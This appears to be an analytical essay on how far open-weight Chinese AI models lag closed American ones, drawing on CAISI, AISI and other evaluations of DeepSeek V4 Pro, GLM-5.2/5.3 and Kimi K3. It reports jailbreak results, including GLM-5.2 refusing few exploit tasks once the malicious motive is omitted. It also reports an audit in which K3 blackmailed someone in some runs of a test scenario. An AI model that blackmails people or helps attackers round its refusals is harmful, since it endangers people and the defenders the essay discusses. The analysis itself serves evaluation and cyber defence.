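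Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, make the same complaint without the arithmetic. They attribute the huge Elo difference to these three tests and object that CAISI estimated part of the hacking score, keeps PortBench private, and scores ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. The objections about the hacking score and ARC-AGI-2 seem fairly weak. Estimating missing answers is a normal use of item response theory, and it does no harm if the tasks V4 Pro attempted were typical of the rest. CAISI also applied its unusual ARC-AGI-2 scoring to the American models.

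Their objection about elicitation, the effort an evaluator makes to bring out a model's full ability, is harder to answer. CAISI ran programming tasks in a basic loop, whereas developers train their models to work in more elaborate programs such as Claude Code. Brand and Lambert write that results from such simple set-ups suggest AI can't yet port applications from one language to another, although Bun, a widely used programming tool, had already moved from Zig to Rust in a million-line change. CAISI says it used the same loop and budget for every model so that scores would be comparable. The comparison is fair only if the basic loop holds every model back equally, which nobody has shown. Brand thinks open models are closer to closed ones than Lambert does.

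### Other ways to measure the lag

Epoch AI also uses item response theory, but it found a lag half as long as CAISI's. Its index combines results from many benchmarks and, according to its *Methodology*, estimates a difficulty for each benchmark, whereas CAISI estimates one for each task. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model at the time was not significantly better. The two dates were four months apart on average.

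Epoch's lag estimate depends heavily on the "not significantly better" criterion. Epoch resampled its benchmark results many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag grew to six months. Epoch also warns that its figures may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and leading companies don't always release their best models. The second problem also affects CAISI's figure, which compares publicly released models.

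CAISI's eight-month lag is for V4 Pro, while Epoch's four-month lag describes the field over five months, including models such as Kimi K2.6. Epoch's table has no score for V4 Pro, so the two figures, though sometimes compared, are not rival measurements of that model. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that AISI found a lag of four to seven months for two models, including V4 Pro, but only on cyberattack tasks.

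A third method needs no common scale. The evaluator picks a benchmark and several scores on it, such as 40%, 45% and 50%, then measures how long after the first closed model the first open-weight model reaches each score. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* applied this method in 2025 to WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. The first open-weight model to match GPT-4 was Meta's Llama-3-405B, more than a year later. OpenAI's o1-preview set a new level in September 2024. DeepSeek's R1 fell short of it four months later, and after eleven months no open-weight model had matched it.

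This method is easier to check than CAISI's, because each lag comes from two named models and two dates. It also doesn't assume that a single number describes a model's ability, or that progress follows a straight line. But it depends on which models were tested. If the evaluator never ran the first open-weight model that could have reached 50%, the measured lag is too long. A single lucky run can also make a lag start or end too early. Some lags, like the one for o1, haven't ended yet. An average that leaves those out makes open-weight models seem to catch up faster than they do, because it counts only the levels they have already reached.

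CAISI's method handles missing tests better and uses all the results at once, but it produces a single number that may not apply to the ability a reader cares about. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, argues that treating the gap as a single distance hides which abilities the open models have matched. V4 Pro, for example, matched GPT-5.5 on one mathematics test but was far behind on hacking.

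### Objections to CAISI's comparisons

The harshest critic of the September 2025 report was the developer Eric Hartford, who has a stake in the matter because he makes models that do not refuse requests. *The Demonization of DeepSeek* calls the report "a political hit piece" and argues that outsiders cannot reproduce results from private benchmarks. Hartford also says that CAISI gave no method for its cost figure and left out open models such as Llama and Mistral, which might have been just as easy to jailbreak.

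The complaint about private tests is correct, but once CAISI publishes a test so that others can reproduce the result, developers can train on it. CAISI has partly compromised by making CTF-Archive public and promising a detailed description of PortBench. The missing comparisons matter most for the jailbreak result. CAISI included one American open-weight model, gpt-oss, but one model is too few to tell whether weak safeguards were a problem with DeepSeek or with open-weight models in general.

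CAISI was more explicit about cost in the V4 Pro report. It excluded American models that performed significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, the unit of text by which developers charge. Only GPT-5.4 mini remained. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved and used the developers' own prices. This is a reasonable way to compare two online services, but it is less useful for estimating the cost of using open weights, since anyone can host V4 Pro and pay whatever their own hardware costs.

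The choice of benchmarks can easily tilt a comparison. Florian Brand says on an Interconnects podcast that at every open model release, each side cites its favourite benchmark, so the same model is described as at the frontier or a year behind. CAISI says it committed to its suite in advance and did not select benchmarks based on results. This rules out dropping a test because V4 Pro did well on it, but the suite could still have been likely to favour American models from the start. Outsiders could check the commitment more easily if CAISI published each suite, with a date, before testing. The suite also changes between evaluations. By July, when CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, the suite no longer included ARC-AGI-2 and had gained a new hacking test, so a change in the measured lag between May and July could partly reflect the different tests.

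Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, said in the September press release that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. Hartford takes this as proof that the report was industrial policy. Lutnick's statement does show what the department wanted from the evaluation, and CAISI's official tasks include assessing the state of international competition in AI, but neither fact shows that the scores were wrong. The V4 Pro report has no such statement from Lutnick, and its cost finding favoured DeepSeek, which would be strange in a document written only to promote American products.

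### What readers of the 2025 reports could have predicted

In the autumn of 2025, it was unclear when an open-weight model would match GPT-5. CAISI's September report gave no date. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed models by three months on average, which implied a match in November. The WeirdML results suggested a wait of perhaps a year or more.

Kimi K2 Thinking came out almost exactly three months after GPT-5, but CAISI's December scores show that it did not match GPT-5, which beat it on seven of eight benchmarks and by more than 30 points on Cybench. On CAISI's measure, open-weight models did not match GPT-5 until V4 Pro, eight and a half months after GPT-5's release. Epoch's later table agrees surprisingly well on this one step. On its index, GPT-5 scores 150.0, Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026, GLM-5.1 reached 149.9 on 7 April, and Kimi K2.6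 passed GPT-5 with 151.6 on 20 April. The margins of error are several points wide, so the order of the closest models could easily be different. Still, the December report gave readers good reason to drop the three-month estimate more than four months before V4 Pro appeared.

The 2025 reports were less useful for predicting how quickly DeepSeek would improve. Four benchmarks appear in both the December report and the V4 Pro report.

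| Benchmark | V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 54.8% | 56.2% | 63.0% | 74% |
| GPQA | 79.3% | 83.8% | 86.9% | 90% |
| SMT 2025 | 86.2% | 93.1% | 91.8% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 77.6% | 84.3% | 91.9% | 97% |

On SWE-Bench Verified, K2 Thinking scored 1.4 points higher than V3.1, and V4 Pro scored about 18 points higher than K2 Thinking. Reading "only a modest improvement" as a sign that Chinese open-weight models were slowing down would have led to a badly wrong forecast for V4 Pro. Changes in CAISI's set-up between the reports may explain some of the larger gain, but probably not most of it. K2 Thinking also came from a different company, so it was not strong evidence about DeepSeek's pace.

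V4 Pro beat GPT-5 on all four of these benchmarks, although CAISI rates the two as similar overall. The newer tests must have lowered V4 Pro's overall score to GPT-5's level. Readers can't check this, because CAISI's table for V4 Pro has no column for GPT-5.

Some of the findings about V3.1 carried over. The best American model, GPT-5.5, still led V4 Pro on eight of the nine benchmarks and tied on the other. Hacking was again one of DeepSeek's weakest areas. The software engineering results were mixed, with V4 Pro trailing by 34 points on PortBench but only 7 on SWE-Bench Verified. The cost finding reversed. In September an American model was 35% cheaper than V3.1 for similar performance, but by May the DeepSeek model was usually cheaper.

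The most alarming result from 2025, the 94% compliance rate under a jailbreak, never got a proper follow-up. The V4 Pro report covered abilities and cost but not safeguards. Two months later, CAISI included V4 in its security tests as a comparison for GLM-5.2, but with different questions and a different set of jailbreaks. These reports therefore don't show whether DeepSeek's safeguards improved between V3.1 and V4 Pro.

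Much of what did carry over could have been predicted without CAISI. In February, Lambert (2026) observed in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that a new open-weight model sets off talk of a closing gap every four to six months. A reader who expected this cycle to continue, with each model better than the last but still behind, would have predicted V4 Pro's overall position about as well as someone who had studied both reports. The reports added detail about the models' weaknesses, and in December they gave evidence against the shortest published estimate of the lag. CAISI did not attempt the kind of numerical forecast that statisticians fit to many model families at once, but its May 2026 trend lines and estimate of an eight-month lag gave readers a figure they could check against the next release.

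## GLM-5.2: a measured lag as a warning to cyber defenders

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, less than two months after the release of DeepSeek V4 Pro. By the end of July, both CAISI and AISI had reported on it. CAISI compared it with American models across several subjects, as it had done with V4 Pro. AISI tested only hacking, and concluded that if open-weight models trail closed ones by a few months, defenders have about that long to prepare for whatever the best closed model can do today.

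### CAISI's assessment

CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, then six months old, and about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, then four months old. Z.ai had placed it higher, between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. CAISI's main evidence against this ranking was that GLM-5.2 scored well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench, CAISI's private programming test.

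The hacking estimate relies partly on ExploitBench, a test that CAISI had not used for V4 Pro. It contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful attack it can. Crashing the program earns a few points, and being able to run any code earns many more. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points, compared with 38% for Opus 4.8, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected defenders. CAISI ran the American models without their outer filters, so the scores reflect the models' capabilities rather than the help an ordinary customer could get from them.

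GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on how testers phrased the request. CAISI gave it 30 hacking requests with a plainly malicious purpose, and it refused most of them, even when testers added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building real attacks but state no malicious purpose. An attacker who left out the motive would face few refusals and would not need to alter the weights.

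### AISI's tasks and simulated network

The first of AISI's two kinds of test was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding a flaw, breaking encryption or working out how a program functions without its source code. The easiest 18 need a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest eight typically need more than ten years of it. Each model had five attempts per task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

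AISI capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens. It acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this cap understates what models can do and that recent models gain the most from a larger budget, which could have distorted the comparison. But when AISI raised the cap to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks, the two open-weight models still matched the same closed ones.

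The second test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with a foothold inside the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking.

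AISI could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long plan. The difference matters to defenders because an attacker might fix poor planning by building better software around the model. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI describes the network as small and weakly defended. It also had no staff monitoring it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so even a model that completed all 32 steps might fail against a well-defended company.

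A full run cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. On narrow tasks that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. On those that V4 Pro and Opus 4.5 both always solved, V4 Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. AISI based these figures on the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models with other providers, so real costs may differ. An attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, but this would help little if every run stalled at the same step.

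### How matched scores become a lag

AISI measures the lag by finding the closed model that performs about as well as the open-weight one and counting the months between their releases. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the narrow tasks and almost seven on the network, which gives the range of four to seven months. This method requires no common scale or trend line, unlike CAISI's item response method, but it is coarse. AISI would probably match a model whose ability fell between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 to one or the other, and because those two came out about three months apart, the choice would change the lag by that much.

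| Open-weight model | Measure | Closest closed model | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro | CAISI, overall (May) | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| V4 Pro | AISI, narrow tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| V4 Pro | AISI, "The Last Ones" | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall (July) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, narrow tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
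| GLM-5.2 | AISI, "The Last Ones" | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

In its summary, AISI estimates that both models are four to seven months behind, which is generous to V4 Pro given its result on the simulated network. AISI gives the network less weight because it has only a few such simulations. That is statistically sensible, but a ransomware attack on a hospital is more like a long attack on a network than a set of separate puzzles.

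*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering vulnerabilities. This gap is even smaller than the one ExploitBench measured, but the results are compatible because finding a flaw is a different skill from turning it into a working attack.

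Some of the rapid catch-up by open-weight models that CAISI's two overall figures suggest may come from a change of tests. In May the best match for V4 Pro was a model from August 2025, and in July the best match for GLM-5.2 was a model from December. Yet V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of each other on seven of the eight benchmarks they share in CAISI's July table. The exception was the hacking set CTF-Archive-Diamond, where GLM-5.2 scored 39% and V4 Pro 32%. The July suite left out the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, on which V4 Pro had done badly, and CAISI did not state a new lag for V4 Pro on the revised suite.

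AISI's claim that the gap has narrowed is similarly uncertain. The older figure of six to ten months comes from internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and AISI gives no results for individual models. The old and new ranges overlap, and the new one is based on two models. The gap has plausibly narrowed, but the evidence is too limited for defenders to rely on the exact amount.

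### Preparation time and adaptation buffers

The preparation time AISI describes gives defenders who already have the best closed models a chance to use them to find and repair weaknesses. The idea predates AISI's study. In 2024, NTIA described the same interval from a government's perspective as a "policymaking runway". *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argued that efforts to limit what AI systems can do should be complemented by more work on helping society adapt to them.

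Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, developed the argument further in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She argues that training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, but reproducing any given level of ability gets cheaper very quickly. To keep a fixed ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid, away from terrorists, a government would have to control ever smaller computers and ever more people. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until the authorities had to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

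Toner criticizes a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to prevent misuse through controls on chips, model weights and use. Toner thinks such controls can delay misuse but not prevent it indefinitely, and that it is better to make good use of the "adaptation buffer", the limited period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI. For cybersecurity, Toner suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the newest models into widely used defensive software, and planning for recovery after a large attack.

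In Toner's account, developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of an ability, and forecasters can lengthen it by predicting the ability sooner so that work starts earlier. A lag study gives defenders a rough estimate of the buffer's length, which helps them decide what they can finish in time and what they should do first, but it doesn't directly lengthen the buffer.

Toner also concedes that the buffer may be too short, for example if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes already-released models much better at hacking. GLM-5.3, which shares GLM-5.2's base model, soon came close to being an example of this. Z.ai said that all of GLM-5.3's gains came from later training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). AISI and CAISI had measured what GLM-5.2 could do as released, which was far short of what its base model could support. Z.ai made the improvement without training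 a new model from scratch, though an outsider would have needed a great deal of skill and computing power to do the same.

### AISI's caution, and what GLM-5.3 did

AISI cautioned, with good reason, that the lag did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. AISI measures progress by how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time. In February it estimated that this time had been doubling every 4.7 months, and both new models then far exceeded the trend. AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. GLM-5.2 typically stalled about a third of the way through. The four months that open-weight developers took to match Opus 4.6 are therefore weak evidence of how long they would need to match these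 much stronger models.

Adding four to seven months to April, despite the caution, would put an open-weight equivalent between August and November. Rubrik (2026), a data security company, cites a longer estimate from a briefing by the industry groups CSA and SANS, which predicted comparable open-weight models within six months to a year.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The company had trained it specifically in security work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and released the weights about two weeks later. Z.ai reported a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, Baptista and Chen write. CAISI had measured 21% for GLM-5.2 and 57% for Mythos Preview, perhaps with a different set-up. If the figures are roughly comparable, an open-weight model had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview at building attacks in less than five months.

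Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, described GLM-5.3 as strong at building complete attacks on its own, like Mythos Preview. They also used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open release is dangerous, but Japan's AI Safety Institute measured GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code at more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

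GLM-5.3 looks weaker on longer attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once in tests by the security research firm Irregular. This was the firm's best result for an open model. GLM-5.3 also looks less capable on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places it where the closed frontier stood six to seven months earlier. Counting back from its release, that is early 2026, before Mythos Preview.

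GLM-5.3 seems to have repeated the April jump in building attacks, but perhaps not in hacking as a whole. The estimates of its lag still fall within the four to seven months AISI measured for GLM-5.2, and a reader who used that range as a forecast would have done better than the industry briefing. One success doesn't show that the method is reliable, and AISI was right not to promise that it was. The tests of GLM-5.2 also gave no sign that its successor would score more than twice as high on ExploitBench within two months.

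### Advice to defenders

Defenders had already heard most of the advice that followed from AISI's measured lag before AISI published it. An assessment by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), covering the period to 2027, had predicted that most threat groups would use or adapt commercial and open-source models. On 1 May 2026 the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent software updates as AI exposed old flaws, The Record reported in *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. According to SQ Magazine, the NCSC wanted organisations to install updates by default and switch on automatic updates, including for embedded devices. It also recommended automatic hot patching, which repairs software while it runs.

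The timing of that advice relied on the same reasoning as AISI's preparation time. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* notes that software vendors were using the strongest tools to fix their products while the public still had no access to them.

Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, pointed out in June that not every system can be updated. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead” Of Threats* reports that he advised organisations to expose fewer systems to attack, deal with outdated ones and tighten control over who can log in. UK ministers wrote an open letter to business leaders asking boards to take responsibility for security, according to a summary by the trade association techUK. The letter recommended Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme for protection against the most common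 attacks, and the NCSC's free Early Warning service. On 22 June, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand told leaders that the timeline for change was months, not years.

This is mostly the advice that agencies give about ordinary attacks, with more urgency. Nearly all of it appeared before CAISI or AISI had published anything about GLM-5.2, so the urgency came from closed models. AISI said only that its findings underscored the NCSC's message. The findings added a rough deadline, which might help a security manager argue for replacing an old system this quarter instead of next year, but they didn't identify which system to replace.

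In July the NCSC set out a more ambitious plan for AI agents to look for weaknesses, contain intrusions and fix problems automatically, according to Futurescot. CPO Magazine reported that the NCSC had not answered questions about when it would start carrying out the plan. Without a start date, the plan is hard to count as preparation for an ability that may spread within seven months.

### Evidence that defenders acted

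The best-documented response is the British government's. For a month, teams from nine government organisations met weekly to scan their own public code with leading AI models. They made 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, according to the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*. One flaw would have let a stranger run code on the system that built a key digital service by posting a specially worded comment. The teams fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

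In the pilot, AI agents produced possible flaws much faster than people could check them, and each confirmed flaw still had to go through the usual repair process. Some of the 407 were already known and covered by other protections. The centre found that the choice of model mattered less than how the teams used it, and that many models near the frontier scanned code about equally well. A model like GLM-5.2 may therefore be good enough for defenders who can't get the best closed models, though attackers can also use it to scan public code.

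Anthropic's Project Glasswing was a larger effort that gave trusted defenders access to Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues say that participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the fix. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could work backwards from fixes Mozilla had published for Firefox and build attacks before the fixes reached users. Faster discovery can therefore help attackers when updates are slow, which supports the NCSC's emphasis on automatic updating.

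Many organisations can't move that quickly. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI points out in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware crew can. The British pilot doesn't show otherwise, because it covered central government teams with specialist help and code that was already public.

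It is also too early to judge the preparation by the attacks that followed. In early October, Lambert saw little public evidence of change more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights. A rush of critical vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks followed, which some called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely but nervously stood by the earlier view, and read reports of overstretched emergency responders as a sign that the system was working. The rise in disclosures could mean that defenders, attackers or both are finding more flaws, and Lambert does not trace the hacks to open-weight models.

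Both documented efforts seem to have begun in response to what closed models could do, not because of the GLM-5.2 tests. Anthropic launched Glasswing in April, two months before GLM-5.2 came out, and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre cites Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 as the background to its pilot.

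## Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro: a tested release and a changed successor

CAISI and AISI reported on GLM-5.2 after its weights were public, but they reported on Kimi K3, the next large Chinese release, before its weights were out. Moonshot AI offered K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of K3's hacking ability on 23 July. In October Moonshot released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and said it had removed hacking material from the training data. Beyond the order of events, there is little evidence that Moonshot did this in response to a danger the testers had found.

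### Eleven days between the service and the weights

Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), says that during the wait the company was settling technical details with open-source maintainers and with the partners that would run the model for customers. Moonshot did not present the wait as a safety measure, but it meant that AISI and CAISI could test K3 while the company controlled every copy. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) noted on launch day that outside developers could not yet inspect, modify or run the model themselves.

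A serious finding during those eleven days could have led Moonshot to postpone releasing the weights, train the model to refuse more, or give it to security teams first. The assessment came out a week after launch, four days before the weights were due. That was enough time to postpone the release, but hardly enough to retrain a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and test it again.

Testers of a hosted model see only what the service returns, which may reflect the host's filters as much as the model, and they can't find out what fine-tuning would bring out. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) says that how K3 was hosted limited the institutes to a selected set of tests.

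The newsletter *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that Moonshot released the weights on schedule, under a restrictive licence. TechInformed describes it as a custom licence that lets other companies run the model on their own machines. The licence is the only visible change that Moonshot might have made because of the findings, but it is weak evidence that they had an effect, since companies often write such licences to protect their own paid service.

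The lack of a delay doesn't show that Moonshot ignored the institutes. Their main finding was that K3 performed well below the best American models at hacking, which a company could reasonably take as support for going ahead.

### What the institutes found

K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench, the set of 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine that CAISI had already used to test GLM-5.2. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports an average of 76.2% for the top American models, which the institutes did not name. K3's lead over GLM-5.2 is less certain than its deficit to the American models, because CAISI's own assessment earlier in July had put GLM-5.2 at 21%, three points lower.

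ExploitBench awards points for each stage of an attack. The model must first reach the faulty code and crash the program, then read and write the program's memory at will, then take control of its execution. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run anything on the target. K3 earned points for earlier stages but did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models achieved it on an average of 20.

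K3 came closer on "The Last Ones", the simulated company network. It reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. TechInformed points out that later steps take more work because they need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. The first 17 steps are therefore probably less than half of the attack. In one of ten runs, however, K3 completed all 32 steps. Four closed models had done this before, the best two in six and seven of ten runs.

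AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone gave it initial access and told it to. One completed run may matter more to an attacker than the average result, because the attacker can repeat failed runs. If each run had a one-in-ten chance of success, ten runs would give a 65% chance of at least one success. But on a monitored network, the failed runs might alert the defenders.

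The finding on safeguards was worse for Moonshot. The institutes switched off the outer filters of the American models to measure their full ability, but they tested K3 with its safeguards in place. Those safeguards did not stop K3 from trying to build exploits or attack the network.

### How much a single benchmark can show

CAISI also placed K3 on its scale of hacking ability, where a 400-point gap means a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. K3 had the widest margin of error on the chart because its score came from ExploitBench alone. The other models had results from more tasks, in several areas of hacking.

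Item response theory makes it possible to see roughly how much this matters. A task gives the most information about a model when the model has an even chance of solving it, and almost none when success or failure is nearly certain. If *p* is the chance of success, each task contributes p(1 − p), and the standard error of the ability estimate is about

1 / √(Σ p(1 − p)).

Suppose K3 had a 32% chance of passing each of 41 pass-or-fail tasks. The sum of p(1 − p) over the tasks would be 8.9, giving a standard error of 0.33 logits, or 58 points on CAISI's scale. The 95% margin would be about 114 points either way, four times the margin CAISI gave for DeepSeek V4 Pro's overall ability. If the hacking frontier rises about as fast as the overall American trend, roughly 54 points a month, K3's lag would be uncertain by about two months in each direction. CAISI's actual margin will differ, because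 ExploitBench gives partial credit and its tasks vary in difficulty.

The true success rates are uncertain too, because the samples are small. Zero successes in 41 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7% on similar tasks. One completed run out of ten is compatible with a true completion rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

None of these margins accounts for the possibility that attacks on V8 are a poor guide to hacking in general. Figures that Moonshot published in October suggest that they may be. K3 solved a third of the tasks on the company's own exploit test, which uses other software and also requires arbitrary code execution. However, Moonshot gave the model a hint and three attempts, and V8 may be a harder target. K3 could build complete exploits for other software, so the zero in the July assessment applies only to the 41 browser flaws and the one set-up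 tested.

### Tests of K3 on other machines

Irregular, the security firm that later tested GLM-5.3, ran its own copy of K3. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model the firm had tested to complete a scenario in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.2 had often got through reconnaissance or an early stage but never finished a scenario. On FrontierCyber, which tests original vulnerability research on real targets, K3 made progress but had no confirmed success.

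Irregular thinks K3 has most of the basic security knowledge it needs but lacks the best closed models' reliability in keeping a long operation going through setbacks. As a rough guide to the lag between K3 and closed models, the firm notes that every publicly evaluated model scored zero on CyScenarioBench at the end of 2025, and that closed models first succeeded in early 2026.

In these results, K3 ranks above GLM-5.2 and below the best closed models, as it did in the joint assessment. So a quick test through Moonshot's service gave the right ranking before the weights were released, which is encouraging for this way of testing.

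Post-release evaluation can't give reliable early warning for every kind of finding. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared K3 on Moonshot's servers with the official weights on another company's servers. In a scenario that tempted the model to blackmail someone, it did so in 4% of runs on Moonshot's service and 22% to 26% on the other. Of a set of harmless requests, 70% failed on Moonshot's service and 4% on the other, a difference Agarwal attributes to Moonshot's filter. The blackmail result is harder to interpret because the second set-up also had the model's step-by-step reasoning turned off, so the audit doesn't show how much of the change came from the missing filter.

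Moonshot's filter seems to have been strict in some subjects and lax in others. It returned empty answers to nearly all of Agarwal's biology questions, but nothing effectively blocked the institutes' hacking tasks, though the institutes may have accessed K3 in a different way. Outside tests generally suggest that the refusals trained into K3 are about as robust as those of other recent models, but this robustness matters less once people can modify the weights.

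### What Moonshot removed from K3.1 Pro

Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October, again as a service first, with the weights to follow by 4 November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training (the later stages of training). Most of the extra effort went into reinforcement learning across hundreds of subject areas. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the download page, lists the same 2.8 trillion parameters as K3. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) confirmed on 27 November that the full weights were out.

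*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the fullest account of what Moonshot did about hacking. The company noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as post-training grew. It traced the improvement to security content in the general data for mid-training (the stage between the long initial training and post-training) and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

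Moonshot then compared the released version with one trained without these removals. The test asks for working exploits of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, with the software's normal protections switched on. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version 81.0%. Moonshot also reported that K3 solved 33.3% and DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

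The new training raised K3's score by 48 points. Without the filter, it would have raised the score by 57, so the filter prevented about a sixth of the increase.

Even that may overstate what Moonshot showed, because the test may have had only 21 tasks. All four scores exactly fit a test of that size, with 7, 17, 18 and 19 tasks solved. The filter's measured effect would then be two tasks, which could easily be chance. A test of 42 or 63 tasks would fit the scores equally well and make the effect somewhat firmer.

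A small effect would not be surprising. Much of the skill needed to exploit a program is ordinary skill at reading code, running tools and working out why something failed, and Moonshot kept the training for that. K3.1 Pro also started from K3, with whatever security capabilities K3 already had. The evidence that Bengio and colleagues cite for filtered data concerns material that a model never learns. Moonshot could not exclude such material from a successor to K3 without training a model from scratch. It also could not withdraw K3, which anyone with enough computing power can train further on security tasks.

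### A relative standard that outsiders can't test

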